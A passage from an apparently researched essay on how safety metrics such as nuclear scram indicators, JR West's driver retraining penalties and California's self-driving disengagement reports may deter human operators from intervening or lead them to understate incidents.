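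The rules have since become more lenient. NEI (2009) clarified that a manual scram at or below 35% power does not count if it takes place under a normal operating procedure. The 2013 guide adds the condition that the scram must complete a planned shutdown. It also excludes from the count shutdowns made in anticipation of an outside threat such as a tornado.

Other rulings depend on the speed of the shutdown. At Diablo Canyon in California, storms can drive kelp into the cooling-water intakes. The NRC decided in 2001 that a controlled shutdown from below 25% power in those conditions would not count as a scram, but a manual or automatic trip would. The operators' choice of method therefore affects the score. The ruling is not evidence that anyone delayed a trip, and a slow shutdown may well be gentler on the plant.

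Plant owners evidently want to keep scrams out of the score. The NRC's list of rulings includes a request from Turkey Point, in Florida, for an exemption from the threshold between green and white, and one from Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, for a one-time exemption covering scrams related to a turbine upgrade. In September 2024, NEI (2024) again asked the NRC to clarify when a manual scram belongs to a normal shutdown. It had withdrawn its proposed examples from the next edition of the guide after the NRC raised questions. These requests concern how to classify a shutdown after it has happened, and do not show what an operator was thinking beforehand.

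### Counting automatic trips only

Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), uses a similar rate, also based on 7,000 hours. On its data sheet, *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)* (2024), plants report only automatic trips. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, has also tracked "unplanned automatic scrams", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A limit to improvement?* (2000).

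The Canadian sheet gives no reason for leaving out manual trips, so the omission is not by itself evidence that the Canadian regulator shared NEI's concern. The regulator may have wanted to avoid deterring operators from tripping reactors manually, or it may just have wanted to know how often equipment triggers the protection system.

A rate that counts only automatic trips gives operators who expect one a reason to shut the reactor down first. This favours early action, which is usually the safer error, but it could also encourage unneeded shutdowns. It also makes the rate harder to interpret, because automatic trips can fall when operators act sooner, even if the equipment has not improved.

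Canadian plants also file a separate form with the regulator, CNSC's *Number of Unplanned Transients*, which lists each reactor trip, whether it was automatic or manual, and the power level beforehand. The regulator can therefore see manual trips, even those that don't raise the plant's trip rate.

### The 72-hour rule

Operators can also respond to a fault by reducing power without shutting the reactor down. A second NRC indicator covers unplanned power changes of more than 20% of full power. A rate above 6 per 7,000 critical hours turns the rating white, and there are no higher thresholds. When the NRC compared its proposed indicators with its earlier judgements of 17 plants, this indicator was one of the two that agreed most closely.

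In most cases a power reduction counts only if it begins less than 72 hours after the plant discovers the problem. The 2013 guide explains that plants typically need 72 hours to assess a fault and to prepare and approve the repair, but that whether a reduction counts depends on the elapsed time, not on how much planning was done. A reduction for the same fault would therefore count after 71 hours but not after 73.

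This gives plants a reason to wait, but there appears to be no published evidence that they do. The guide requires plants to document when they discovered the problem and when they began to reduce power, using logs, meeting minutes or similar records. Someone with access to those records could plot the intervals and check whether power reductions cluster just after 72 hours. The disputes that reach the NRC are less useful, because a plant that had waited past 72 hours would have nothing to dispute.

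A cluster would not by itself show deliberate waiting, since some plants would reach the third day just by taking the usual time to plan the repair. A well-planned power reduction may also be safer than a hurried one. Plants cannot wait with every fault, because their licences limit how long they can run with important equipment out of service. One NRC ruling discusses a limit of seven hours. Waiting also does not avoid the count if a slowly worsening fault suddenly passes its planned limit and requires a rapid response, because the guide counts that power reduction. Any deliberate waiting would be easiest with faults that seem stable and that the licence allows the plant to tolerate for several days.

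### What the scram records can show

The indicator has not stopped operators from shutting reactors down by hand. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally on a trade website, lists 779 scrams at US reactors from 2011 to mid-2026. Of these, 464 were automatic and 315 (40%) were manual, or about 20 manual scrams a year.

These figures cannot show how many manual shutdowns there would have been without the indicator. The manual count is a total for the whole period, so it does not show whether the manual share has risen or fallen. Even a yearly breakdown would begin 11 years after the NRC introduced the indicator and would not include any earlier years for comparison. The yearly total of all shutdowns has fallen from a peak of 69 in 2013, but better equipment and plant closures would both reduce it. The NRC also warns that its scram database, which goes back to 2011, does not exactly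 match the indicator, because staff compile it to learn from events rather than to rate plants.

The totals suggest that reactors are seldom close to the formal penalty. With roughly a hundred reactors operating, 50 scrams a year is about one per reactor every two years, far below the four that would usually turn a rating white. If the white rating is what deters operators, the effect should appear mainly at reactors that already have three scrams on their record, where the manual share of further scrams should be lower than elsewhere. Few reactors reach three, so the comparison would need many years of data. It would also miss any pressure from a company that set itself a stricter target than the NRC's.

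### The proposal of 2026

A third NRC indicator counts scrams with complications, such as the loss of the main system that feeds water to the reactor or its steam generators. More than one such scram in four quarters turns the rating white. In 2007 this indicator replaced "scrams with loss of normal heat removal", which had been hard to apply and had drawn the same warning about operators in 2000.

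That earlier indicator could penalise what operators did after a shutdown. In July 2002, three minutes after an automatic scram, operators at one plant closed the main steam valves because pressure in the cooling system was falling towards the level that starts emergency cooling. The plant argued that the operators had followed its procedures. The NRC ruled that the event counted as a loss of normal heat removal because the operators had closed the valves to deal with an abnormal condition.

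In April 2026 NEI proposed abolishing the complications indicator. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues that it adds nothing, because the main indicator already counts every unplanned scram and NRC inspectors follow up on each one. The threshold for the complications indicator does not come from a risk model. The indicator is also often disputed, and was the subject of four of the eight questions plants had submitted about the indicators since 2022. The paper cites a 2024 law and a presidential order that both call for reducing duplication and unnecessary burden in regulation.

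The NRC's technical basis document reports that, in a test on past events, the indicator picked up every scram that other programmes had singled out as a possible accident precursor or as needing a special inspection, wherever there was enough information to judge. An indicator that separates the more serious scrams from the rest comes closer to what Diaz wanted than a plain total does. NEI's proposal would leave only the plain total, and it relies on that total including manual scrams, although NEI had objected to their inclusion in 2000. The paper mentions deterrence of operators only as part of the history.

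The proposal has to go through the NRC's formal process for changing its indicators. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* describes how the staff and the industry review such proposals at periodic public meetings. If the NRC approves this one, NEI intends to record the change in a published ruling until it can revise the guide.

Riti's second *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (May 2026) reports that on 26 January the NRC's commissioners approved a change to another part of the agency's oversight. White inspection findings that a plant identifies itself will no longer count when the NRC decides how much oversight the plant needs. White is the lowest level of finding that can bring closer oversight. The NRC's staff had recommended the change to encourage plants to find and fix problems before an accident tests the equipment, but manual scrams have no comparable exemption.

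## Penalties for train drivers before the Amagasaki derailment

On the morning of 25 April 2005, a commuter train near Amagasaki, in western Japan, entered a curve with a 70 km/h speed limit at about 116 km/h. Five of the seven cars derailed, the front two hit an apartment building, and the driver and 106 passengers died. The operator, West Japan Railway (JR West), took drivers off their trains for retraining after recorded errors, and this driver had been retrained three times. JR West's penalty fell on the driver personally, whereas the scram indicator affects an American reactor operator only through managers who care about the plant's rating.

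The fullest account is the official accident report, the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2007). It gives strong evidence that staff understated an error, but much weaker evidence that fear of a penalty affected the driver's choice of brake.

### Nikkin kyoiku

JR West's retraining was known as *nikkin kyoiku*, roughly "day-shift education". The company took drivers off the train roster and put them on day shifts, where they wrote explanations, statements of remorse and reports. The commission found no company rules on what the retraining should contain or how long it should last, and the head of each depot decided both. Drivers could be retrained for events ranging from accidents to overshooting a stopping point by less than 50 metres or arriving late for roll call. In the two financial years before the derailment, the Osaka branch retrained drivers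 after 321 events. The median retraining lasted three days and the longest lasted 44.

One driver told investigators that writing the reports had helped him understand how he reacted under stress. Another, who had left his train on a private errand, had to spend several days on a station platform greeting every driver who arrived. The head of the Amagasaki driver's depot defended setting no time limit, arguing that a fixed period might end before the driver had understood the error.

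The driver was 23 and had held the job for 11 months. In 2002, when he was a conductor, his train ran through a station where it should have stopped, and he did not pull the emergency brake switch. He received four days of retraining. He received one day of retraining in 2003 for dozing on duty, and 13 days in June 2004 for overshooting a station by 100 metres. The 2004 retraining cost him about 47,000 yen in pay and allowances and another 50,000 yen from his bonus. A woman who knew him recalled him saying that one more mistake would end his time as a driver.

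In the 2002 case, JR West penalised something close to a missed intervention. Its system covered many kinds of error and did not simply count interventions. But at the end of each shift, drivers had to report any use of the emergency brake, and they could be sent for retraining if their own mistake had caused it. Four drivers in the Osaka figures had triggered the brake by setting a switch wrongly, and their median retraining was six days. One of the four, who had given a false account, received 19 days. JR West said that a false report did not automatically lengthen retraining, but that finding out the reasons for it could take time. Its disciplinary guidelines also allowed suspension or a pay cut for concealing a punishable event.

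### A 72-metre overrun reported as 8 metres

Shortly before nine that morning, the driver took an empty train into Takarazuka station, crossing points at about 65 km/h where the limit was 40 km/h. An automatic brake stopped the train because he had not acknowledged a warning of a red signal ahead. JR West's rules required him to call the control centre before resetting the brake, but the commission found that he reset it without calling.

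He then took the train back towards Amagasaki with passengers. At Itami station he braked late, overshot the stopping point by 72 metres and had to reverse, leaving about 80 seconds behind schedule. Between 2002 and 2004, JR West had cut 50 seconds from the standard running times on this route, and its rules required drivers to make up delays without exceeding the speed limits. The driver reached 124 or 125 km/h where the maximum was 120.

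Soon after leaving Itami, the driver phoned the conductor at the other end of the train and asked whether he could "knock it down a bit". The conductor understood this as a request to report a shorter overrun. He answered that the train had gone quite a long way, then hung up because a passenger was rapping on the window to demand an apology for the delay.

The conductor nevertheless radioed the control centre that the train had overrun by 8 metres. He believed the true distance was 30 to 40 metres. He had heard that drivers were not punished severely for an overrun of about 5 metres, but that figure seemed too low, so he said 8. The dispatcher noticed that a delay of a minute and a half was long for such a small overrun, but did not suspect a false report.

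This is suppression of a record, the third of the four forms described in the opening section, although the two men understated a driving error rather than an intervention. The evidence is unusually direct, since a recording of the radio call survives and the conductor admitted it, saying he had done it to help the driver. Another driver at the same depot told investigators that he had asked conductors to understate his overruns, and that conductors had asked him not to report doors they had closed too early.

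The driver did report some of his errors. In 2004 he filed voluntary near-miss reports on a 15-metre overrun and on an automatic stop short of a station. Neither is listed as a reason for any of his three periods of retraining. He may have been willing to report minor events but afraid to report those likely to get him taken off the trains again.

### Which brake the driver used

A popular explanation of the derailment is that the driver used the ordinary brake on the curve because he would have had to report using the emergency brake. Early press accounts disagreed on which brake he used. Railway Gazette first reported that he had applied the emergency brake about 70 metres before the curve. After the commission's interim report in September 2005, the magazine reported that he had braked normally after entering the curve and, to the investigators' surprise, had not used the emergency brake.

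The data in the final report support the later account. The driver began braking just inside the curve and moved through the ordinary brake's eight settings, reaching the strongest after a little over three seconds. The train derailed almost immediately afterwards. The emergency brake came on at that point, but the commission attributed this to the equipment, not to the driver's handle. Investigators found the handle in the emergency position after the crash, but this does not show when it moved there.

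The choice of brake made little difference to how quickly the train could slow down. In the commission's tests with a similar train, the strongest ordinary setting slowed it by 4.0 to 4.3 km/h each second, and the emergency brake slowed it by 4.3 km/h each second at high speed. Emergency braking from the same moment would have slowed the train by at most about 17 km/h in the four seconds before the derailment, leaving it at nearly 100 km/h. The Japan Times' *JR, train driver faulted in final report on crash* gives the delay in braking as 16 to 22 seconds. This delay mattered far more, since sixteen seconds of moderate braking would have slowed the train by at least 40 km/h.

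Fear of a report is also hard to reconcile with the danger the driver faced. In the threshold formula, a penalty prevents action only if it is large compared with the harm the person expects to suffer. A driver in the front cab who realised that the train was about to overturn is unlikely to have risked his life to avoid a fortnight of writing reports. If he did not realise it, he had no reason to consider the emergency brake.

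The driver may also have used the ordinary brake because JR West's rules described the emergency brake as a means of stopping a train. The company told investigators that it had not expected drivers to use it just to slow down. On some trains, the brakes did not apply if the handle was left between the strongest ordinary setting and the emergency position. The driver had lost braking this way for two or three seconds during his 15-metre overrun in 2004, which could have made him wary of pushing the handle that far.

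The driver's braking at Itami fits the popular explanation better. A voice alarm warned that he was approaching too fast to stop, and the rules required immediate emergency braking unless he was already braking for the station. He instead used one of the two strongest ordinary settings and added a reserve brake meant for equipment failures. Drivers did not have to report using the reserve brake. He did not move the handle to the emergency position until about three seconds after the conductor triggered emergency braking from the rear.

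The driver's braking could have been an attempt to stop without creating another reportable event. He could equally have been trying every control within reach, and he had used the emergency brake during his 100-metre overrun the year before. A habit of avoiding the emergency brake might also have carried over to the curve without deliberate thought. That is conjecture, because the driver died and nobody recorded his reasons.

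### Attention on the radio

In the statement of cause that Izumi quotes in English in *Placing Blame on the Driver Alone Will Not Lead to a Culture*, the commission presumed that the driver braked late because he was not paying attention to the track. In its account, he was listening to the conductor's radio call, afraid that the conductor had refused his request for a false report, and thinking of excuses to avoid retraining. The commission said only that JR West's penalties may have influenced the request. The quoted passage does not mention the choice of brake.

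The timing supports this explanation. The train passed the point where braking should have begun while the dispatcher was repeating "8 metres", or within about five seconds afterwards. Investigators found the radio in the driver's cab switched on and set to the right channel. As the first car began to tip, a passenger in it saw the driver holding the handle in his usual posture, with no sign of panic. None of this proves what he was thinking, but this explanation accounts for the delay in braking, while the supposed fear of reporting an emergency brake does not.

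If the commission was right, the penalty did harm in a way that the threshold formula leaves out. The formula describes a person who sees a possible hazard and weighs the consequences of acting. The driver was instead worrying about an event that had already happened, and the worry may have kept him from noticing the next hazard. In signal detection terms, this would have reduced his sensitivity rather than made his criterion stricter. A supervisor who has just intervened and expects trouble over it could be distracted in the same way.

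### Who was supervising whom

The driver controlled this train's speed, and automatic equipment could brake if he made certain errors, as it had at Takarazuka. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which a human supervises an automated system. The equipment did not check speed at the curve where the train derailed. In September 2003, JR West had approved equipment that could, but it was not yet in use. Slowing for the curve was therefore part of the driver's ordinary work, and his failure to do so was not a missed intervention in an automated system.

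The conductor's position was closer to a supervisor's, because he had an emergency brake switch and was not driving. He used it at Itami, but only after the front of the train had passed the stopping point. Senior colleagues had told him that nobody would blame him for using it there. But he told the commission that nobody had ever instructed him to use it when a train was speeding between stations, and that he would be scolded for using it while a driver was making up time.

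This is direct testimony that a conductor, who had the power to stop a train, expected trouble for doing so. It does not show that this kept him from stopping the train on 25 April. He thought the driver was making up time in the normal way, and a company official said that conductors did not generally learn the speed limits. A conductor who did not know the limit could not have recognised the hazard, even if there had been no penalty for stopping.

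### What followed at JR West

In May 2005 JR West announced a five-point safety policy and plans for a safety advisory panel, Railway Gazette reported. The transport minister refused to let services resume until the line had the improved automatic protection. The following year, on the panel's advice, the company founded an institute to study human error and other human factors in safety.

The commission recommended that retraining focus on preventing accidents and rely less on exhortation, according to a summary by its successor, the Japan Transport Safety Board. It also called on JR West not to punish employees who report incidents, according to The Japan Times. Non-punitive reporting schemes in aviation follow the same principle. In *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, a statement prepared almost 16 years after the derailment, JR West called it an organisational accident and asked why it had managed crews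 in a way that people regarded as punitive. This admission about the old system does not show how freely drivers report errors under the new one.

The Japan Times' *Accident report leaked to JR West* describes how a member of the official investigation commission gave the company's president a draft of the report and called for the deletion of a clause unfavourable to JR West. Because this pressure was in the company's favour, it gives no reason to think that the commission exaggerated the role of penalties. A victims' group objected that the stated cause was too narrow because it covered only the driver's speeding. According to ALPA Japan's *JR 西日本福知山線事故課題検討会の報告（1）* (2011), the group and JR West held 16 meetings and published a joint review in April 2011.

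### A 30-centimetre movement at Hirosaki

A driver at a separate company, East Japan Railway (JR East), faced a similar choice about whether to report an incident on 2 May 2009. According to Izumi, an official of the East Japan Railway Workers' Union, the driver stopped an empty train at Hirosaki station and got out to unlock a door for the conductor. The train moved 30 centimetres before he could get back and apply the emergency brake. He had 15 minutes to prepare for the return journey and did not report the movement.

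After leaving on time, he felt a jolt as the train crossed points limited to 25 km/h. He used the ordinary brake, felt a second jolt, braked again and saw that he was travelling at 56 km/h. The train stopped a kilometre further on without derailing. He had not noted the limit in his timetable, and union members believed he had forgotten to check it because he was worrying about whether to report the 30 centimetres.

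According to Izumi, JR East's analysis found that the driver should have used the emergency brake at the first jolt, and the same finding mentioned his worry about retraining. This links fear of retraining to the choice of brake more closely than the evidence from Amagasaki does. But Izumi was arguing the driver's case against the company, and Izumi's account does not quote the driver saying he used the ordinary brake because of that fear.

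The local workplace displayed staff errors on a whiteboard near the roll-call area. Union members said this made people reluctant to report errors, and that drivers hoped someone else would make a mistake so their own would be wiped off the board. JR East accepted that the 30-centimetre movement was a background factor but saw no need to investigate it further. After about two months of retraining and observation, the company disqualified the man from driving. It also installed automatic train protection at the points.

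## California's disengagement reports, 2015 to 2026

Until 2026, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report how often the self-driving system switched off during a drive, an event called a *disengagement*. Either the system or the *test driver*, the person in the car who takes over when needed, can cause one. Like the scram indicator for American reactors, the count was a measure of the company that depended on its staff's decisions. Journalists used it to rank companies, and some engineers warned that the ranking gave test drivers a reason to avoid taking over. There appears to be no published evidence that it led any particular driver to do so.

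### The legal definition

According to *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began its testing programme in September 2014 and published the companies' reports every year. Companies reported the miles they drove in autonomous mode, their disengagements and the reasons for them.

The definition in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* covered only two kinds of disengagement. The first was a deactivation after a failure in the technology was detected, and the second was a takeover by the test driver when "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the driver to "take immediate manual control".

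The rule did not define "safe operation" or how quickly a driver had to act for control to be "immediate", as *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out. Companies therefore had to decide for themselves which takeovers to report. If a driver takes the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, engineers can only estimate afterwards, perhaps with a simulation, whether the car would have corrected itself. One company might report every such takeover and another only those where the simulation ends in a collision, and both could claim to be following the rule.

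The writer Brad Templeton, in *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, separates true safety interventions, which prevent a collision, a breach of the law or another safety incident, from precautionary ones, where the driver only fears a problem. The rule's wording clearly covers the first kind, but whether it covers the second is debatable. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement more broadly than its text does, as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". If the agency itself read the rule that broadly, companies could easily have read it differently from one another.

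### Miles per disengagement

Journalists compared companies by the number of autonomous miles they drove per disengagement. The table shows how widely this figure varied in 2019. The first four figures come from Claims Journal. The last is calculated from the rate of 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles in Urmson (2020), *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*.

| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
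|---|---|
| Waymo (owned by Alphabet) | 13,219 |
| Cruise (backed by General Motors) | 12,221 |
| Zoox | about 1,700 |
| Apple | about 118 |
| Aurora | about 94 |

Apple's figure had been about one mile the year before, but the company had also cut its test mileage sharply. Tesla reported a single 12-mile drive, with no disengagements, so its ratio is undefined.

In the previous year's report, Waymo's miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), which nevertheless called disengagements a "messy statistic". A year after the results in the table, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse". It put Waymo at 29,944.69 miles and Cruise at 28,520.34, though the definition of a disengagement was not precise enough to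 justify two decimal places.

The DMV did not endorse these rankings. Its spokesman told Claims Journal that the reports "are not intended to compare one company with another", because companies tested in different ways, places and conditions. Unlike the NRC, which has such a threshold for scrams, California set no disengagement rate above which a company would face closer oversight. A company with a high rate mainly risked its reputation with the public and investors.

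### Koopman's argument about incentives

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, argued against the metric on his blog, Safe Autonomy. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one with an identical car and less cautious drivers. The metric therefore rewards companies whose drivers give the car "a little more slack", especially if the next round of funding depends on the figure.

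Koopman argues that people in a very competitive market may come to let borderline cases go because the numbers look better and the car is probably safe enough. He does not accuse companies of doing this deliberately. Drivers can come to tolerate more before they intervene even if nobody tells them to, though how much pressure reaches them depends on conditions inside companies such as Uber and Tesla.

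He imagines a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver, whose employer wants good disengagement numbers, sees no cross traffic and lets the car continue. Nobody gets hurt and the company has nothing to report, so its engineers may never learn about the fault.

Easy miles also improve a company's disengagement rate. Circling an empty block in fine weather at four in the morning produces many miles and few disengagements, unlike crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. A company making excellent progress may even see its rate worsen because it has started testing in rain or trained its drivers to be more careful.

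Koopman's last concern is how companies filter the disengagements they report. Leaving out a planned switch-off at the end of the day is sensible. But a company that reports a disengagement only if a simulation shows a collision would leave out cases where the car would have missed a pedestrian by an inch as well as those where it would have missed by 20 feet. He recommended that California stop requiring the reports and instead collect measures of how safely companies test. In his post, he argues from incentives and does not describe a real case in which a driver held back from intervening.

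### The companies' objections and the case for the reports

Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that judging companies by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to act. He was predicting how drivers would react, not reporting that Aurora's drivers had done so. His experience of running test programmes gives the prediction some weight, although Aurora had one of the poorer disengagement figures.

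Urmson called it "misguided" to use the statistics as a measuring stick, since miles on an empty highway are not comparable with miles in a dense city. Aurora's own rate hardly changed between 2018 and 2019, going from 11.5 to 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, but in a typical mile in 2019 its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians. If the harder driving offset an improvement in the software, the rate would not have shown the improvement.

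The two companies at the top of the ranking also objected. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use, and Waymo said the metric did not distinguish its performance from that of others. They had no bad result to excuse, though any company may prefer to disclose less. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

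GM Authority (2020) reported that Vogt himself thought the data useful for giving the public a sense of the testing. For years the public had little other data, and in early 2020 the reports contained the only standardised measure of the technology available to Americans. Arizona and Florida attracted testing partly because they required no such disclosure. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog supported standard reporting forms because they would make companies easier to compare, although the DMV said the reports were not meant for that purpose.

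In June 2025 San Francisco's transport authority asked the DMV to require companies to report disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles (full list in SFCTA, 2025). This is better than publishing disengagements alone, because a missed intervention that ends in a crash would appear in the collision rate. A company whose disengagements fell while its collisions rose would attract suspicion.

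The ranking probably had some meaning. Waymo's cars went more than 100 times as far between disengagements as Apple's, and reporting habits seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. But a slightly different reading of "safe operation" could have reversed the 8% difference between Waymo and Cruise.

### What the reports can show about suppression

Ward (2024) writes in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* that the reports recorded whether each disengagement came from a technology failure, a manual override or something else. Manual overrides counted as disengagements, so the figures depended partly on when drivers chose to take over.

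A small change in that choice would have had a large effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the lowest rate in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles. If a company had that rate and its drivers initiated 65 of the 76, choosing not to intervene in a third of those situations would leave about 54 disengagements. The company's average would rise from about 13,200 miles per disengagement to about 18,500 without any improvement in the car.

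The reports show that drivers took over, but not whether they did so as often as they should have. A researcher could compare these takeovers with automatic disengagements over time. If drivers became more reluctant to take over while the car stayed the same, their takeovers should fall and the automatic disengagements should hold steady. But companies keep changing their software, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that they may also change the threshold at which the system disengages itself. The reports also did not record what types of road the cars had driven on, so a fall in either kind of disengagement could reflect easier routes.

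A field test near Munich gives an idea of how much filtering can matter. *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a research vehicle with open-source software that drove 236 km in ordinary traffic, with 30 human takeovers. An expert reviewed the logs and sorted the takeovers by cause and severity. Six were over-cautious, with no provable fault in the system. In another five, a remote operator helped the car after it had stopped safely but could not continue on its own.

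Counting all 30 disengagements gives one every 7.9 km. Excluding the 11 in which safe operation was judged not to have required a takeover gives one every 12.4 km, which makes the same car on the same rides look more than 50% better. Other takeovers would be hard to exclude under any definition. In two of them, the connection between the software and the vehicle failed while the car was steering, and the car nearly hit the edge of the road.

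*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses of the California reports that found substantial differences in how companies reported and where they drove. It also points out that the company being judged usually holds the most complete records. These differences make the rankings unreliable, but they are not evidence of suppression, because a company that has always used a narrow definition of disengagement has not changed its behaviour in response to the count. To find suppression, researchers would need internal logs from before and after a company came under pressure over its figure, or testimony from its drivers.

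### The rules adopted on 28 April 2026

The California DMV abolished disengagement reports when it adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies had opposed plans to expand the reports. Puro (2024), writing for the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, called the additional reporting and compliance duties in an early draft "overly burdensome". The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* shows that by December 2025 the agency had accepted the case for replacing reports of disengagements with reports of system failures.

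The *Final Statement of Reasons* explains the decision. Companies had argued that disengagements, immobilised vehicles and system failures all cover situations in which the car stops driving itself, and that disengagements are the least directly related to safety because they often happen for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV agreed. It wanted to collect data on real performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices", and to spare companies from reporting events unrelated to safety.

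The DMV did not mention incentives on test drivers when it explained its reporting rules. It came closest with the phrase about conservative safety practices, which acknowledged that a company's caution could raise its count. But the DMV treated this as a flaw in the data, whereas Koopman worried that the count would make drivers less cautious. The agency took his advice to drop the reports but did not adopt his main reason.

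The main new measure counts each "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines the failure as a malfunction, in the self-driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work "on a sustained basis". This includes cases where the system still drives but performs worse. Companies testing with a driver must report every month the time, place and cause of each takeover the driver made in response to such a failure.

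Companies must report each *vehicle immobilisation* of a driverless car. This is a stop in an active traffic lane after which the car cannot continue by itself and someone must retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. The report must include how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

The third new count covers hard braking during testing. An event counts if the car is in autonomous mode on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph). The DMV had narrowed its original definition because counting harmless or appropriate braking might have misled the public about safety.

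### How the new counts could be suppressed

The system-failure count should discourage test drivers much less than the old one, because a precautionary takeover with no failure behind it no longer counts. The threshold formula shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that a driver suffers the penalty *k* only for needed interventions, and that these are the ones the company reports as responses to system failures. Stepping in then costs *k* with probability *p* and *c* otherwise, so the driver should act when

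*p* > *c* / (*h* + *c* − *k*).

With the figures from the earlier worked example and a penalty of 5, the threshold is 1.04%. It was 0.99% with no penalty and 5.9% when every intervention counted. The penalty now has little effect because most worrying situations turn out to be harmless, and drivers are not penalized for stepping in during those.

This result depends on drivers trusting the company to classify their takeovers correctly. The company can also more easily keep events out of the figures, because it decides whether the driver was responding to a malfunction. If software working as designed misjudges a gap in traffic, a company might call the takeover precautionary. The count also leaves out any failure where the driver does nothing.

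The definition of an immobilisation gives companies a different way to lower the count. A car that a worker moves after five minutes counts, but one that stands in a traffic lane for 20 minutes and then drives on by itself does not. The company therefore has a reason to wait, or to have a remote assistant advise the car, instead of sending someone to drive it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly uses the episode to illustrate immobilisation, but it also says that the cars eventually completed their trips, so many of those stops might not have counted under the new rule.

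A separate penalty now limits how long a company can gain by leaving a car where it is. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the fines apply when a car is in the way for more than 30 minutes. The company can still gain by leaving the car for less time than that, or for longer where no emergency crew needs to pass.

Hard braking is the most difficult of the three for staff to hide, because sensors can measure it and nobody has to judge whether it was necessary. Counting it may even encourage intervention, because only braking in autonomous mode is included. A test driver who takes over early can prevent an event from being recorded, much as a reactor operator can avoid an automatic trip by shutting down first. The company can also test on slower streets or program the car to brake just gently enough to avoid being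 counted. Gentler braking may reduce rear-end collisions, but it would be dangerous when the car needs to stop quickly.

These counts may matter more to companies than disengagements did. Applicants for a commercial permit must submit their record of system failures during testing over the previous year. The DMV can also now restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours, whereas the 2018 rules allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. An agency will probably use milder penalties more often than severe ones, which gives companies more reason to keep every count low. Collision reports, which the new rules require under every type of permit, are a useful check, because a driver who avoids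 intervening to keep the counts low risks a collision that must be reported.

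## Test drivers at Uber and Tesla

Companies' reports to California reveal little about what managers wanted from test drivers, but leaked documents, a crash investigation and interviews with staff reveal more about Uber and Tesla. Uber tracked how far its cars drove between interventions, wanted a smooth ride for its new chief executive, and used software that limited hard braking. In March 2018 one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. There appears to be no published evidence that an Uber driver held off taking over to improve a figure, but Tesla test drivers have said their supervisors wanted them to wait before taking over.

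### Uber's three measures

In early 2017 Uber's self-driving unit measured the average distance its cars drove between events of each of three kinds. The table gives fleet-wide figures from IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, which drew on documents obtained by the news site Recode.

| Event | Meaning | Miles between events, January to March 2017 |
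|---|---|---|
| Intervention | The driver takes over, with some exclusions | 0.9 in January, 1.0 in February, then 0.71 and 0.8 |
| Critical intervention | The driver prevents injury or more than $5,000 of damage | 125 in early February, then 50, 160, 115 and 196 |
| "Bad experience" | Harsh braking or other uncomfortable driving | 4.5 in mid-January, 2 in February |

Results also depended on the route, as Anand reported in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. In the week of 5 March, cars on Scottsdale Road, a straight multi-lane street in Arizona, averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and two miles between bad experiences. On a loop at Arizona State University, they averaged 1.3 miles between interventions and seven between bad experiences, and drove 449 miles without a critical intervention.

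At the fleet's March rates, 20,000 miles of driving would involve about 25,000 interventions, of which only about 100 would be critical. Preventing the critical ones would therefore barely change the miles per intervention. A manager who wanted to raise that figure would have to reduce the others, either by improving the car or by having drivers tolerate more before stepping in. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Anand that the drivers in early 2017 appeared to intervene regularly out of caution, even when an accident might not be imminent.

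The critical measure was erratic. In early February, when the fleet was driving about 18,000 miles a week, a fall from 125 miles per critical intervention to 50 would mean a rise from roughly 140 such interventions a week to 360. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that. New software, different routes or a change in how staff classified takeovers could have contributed.

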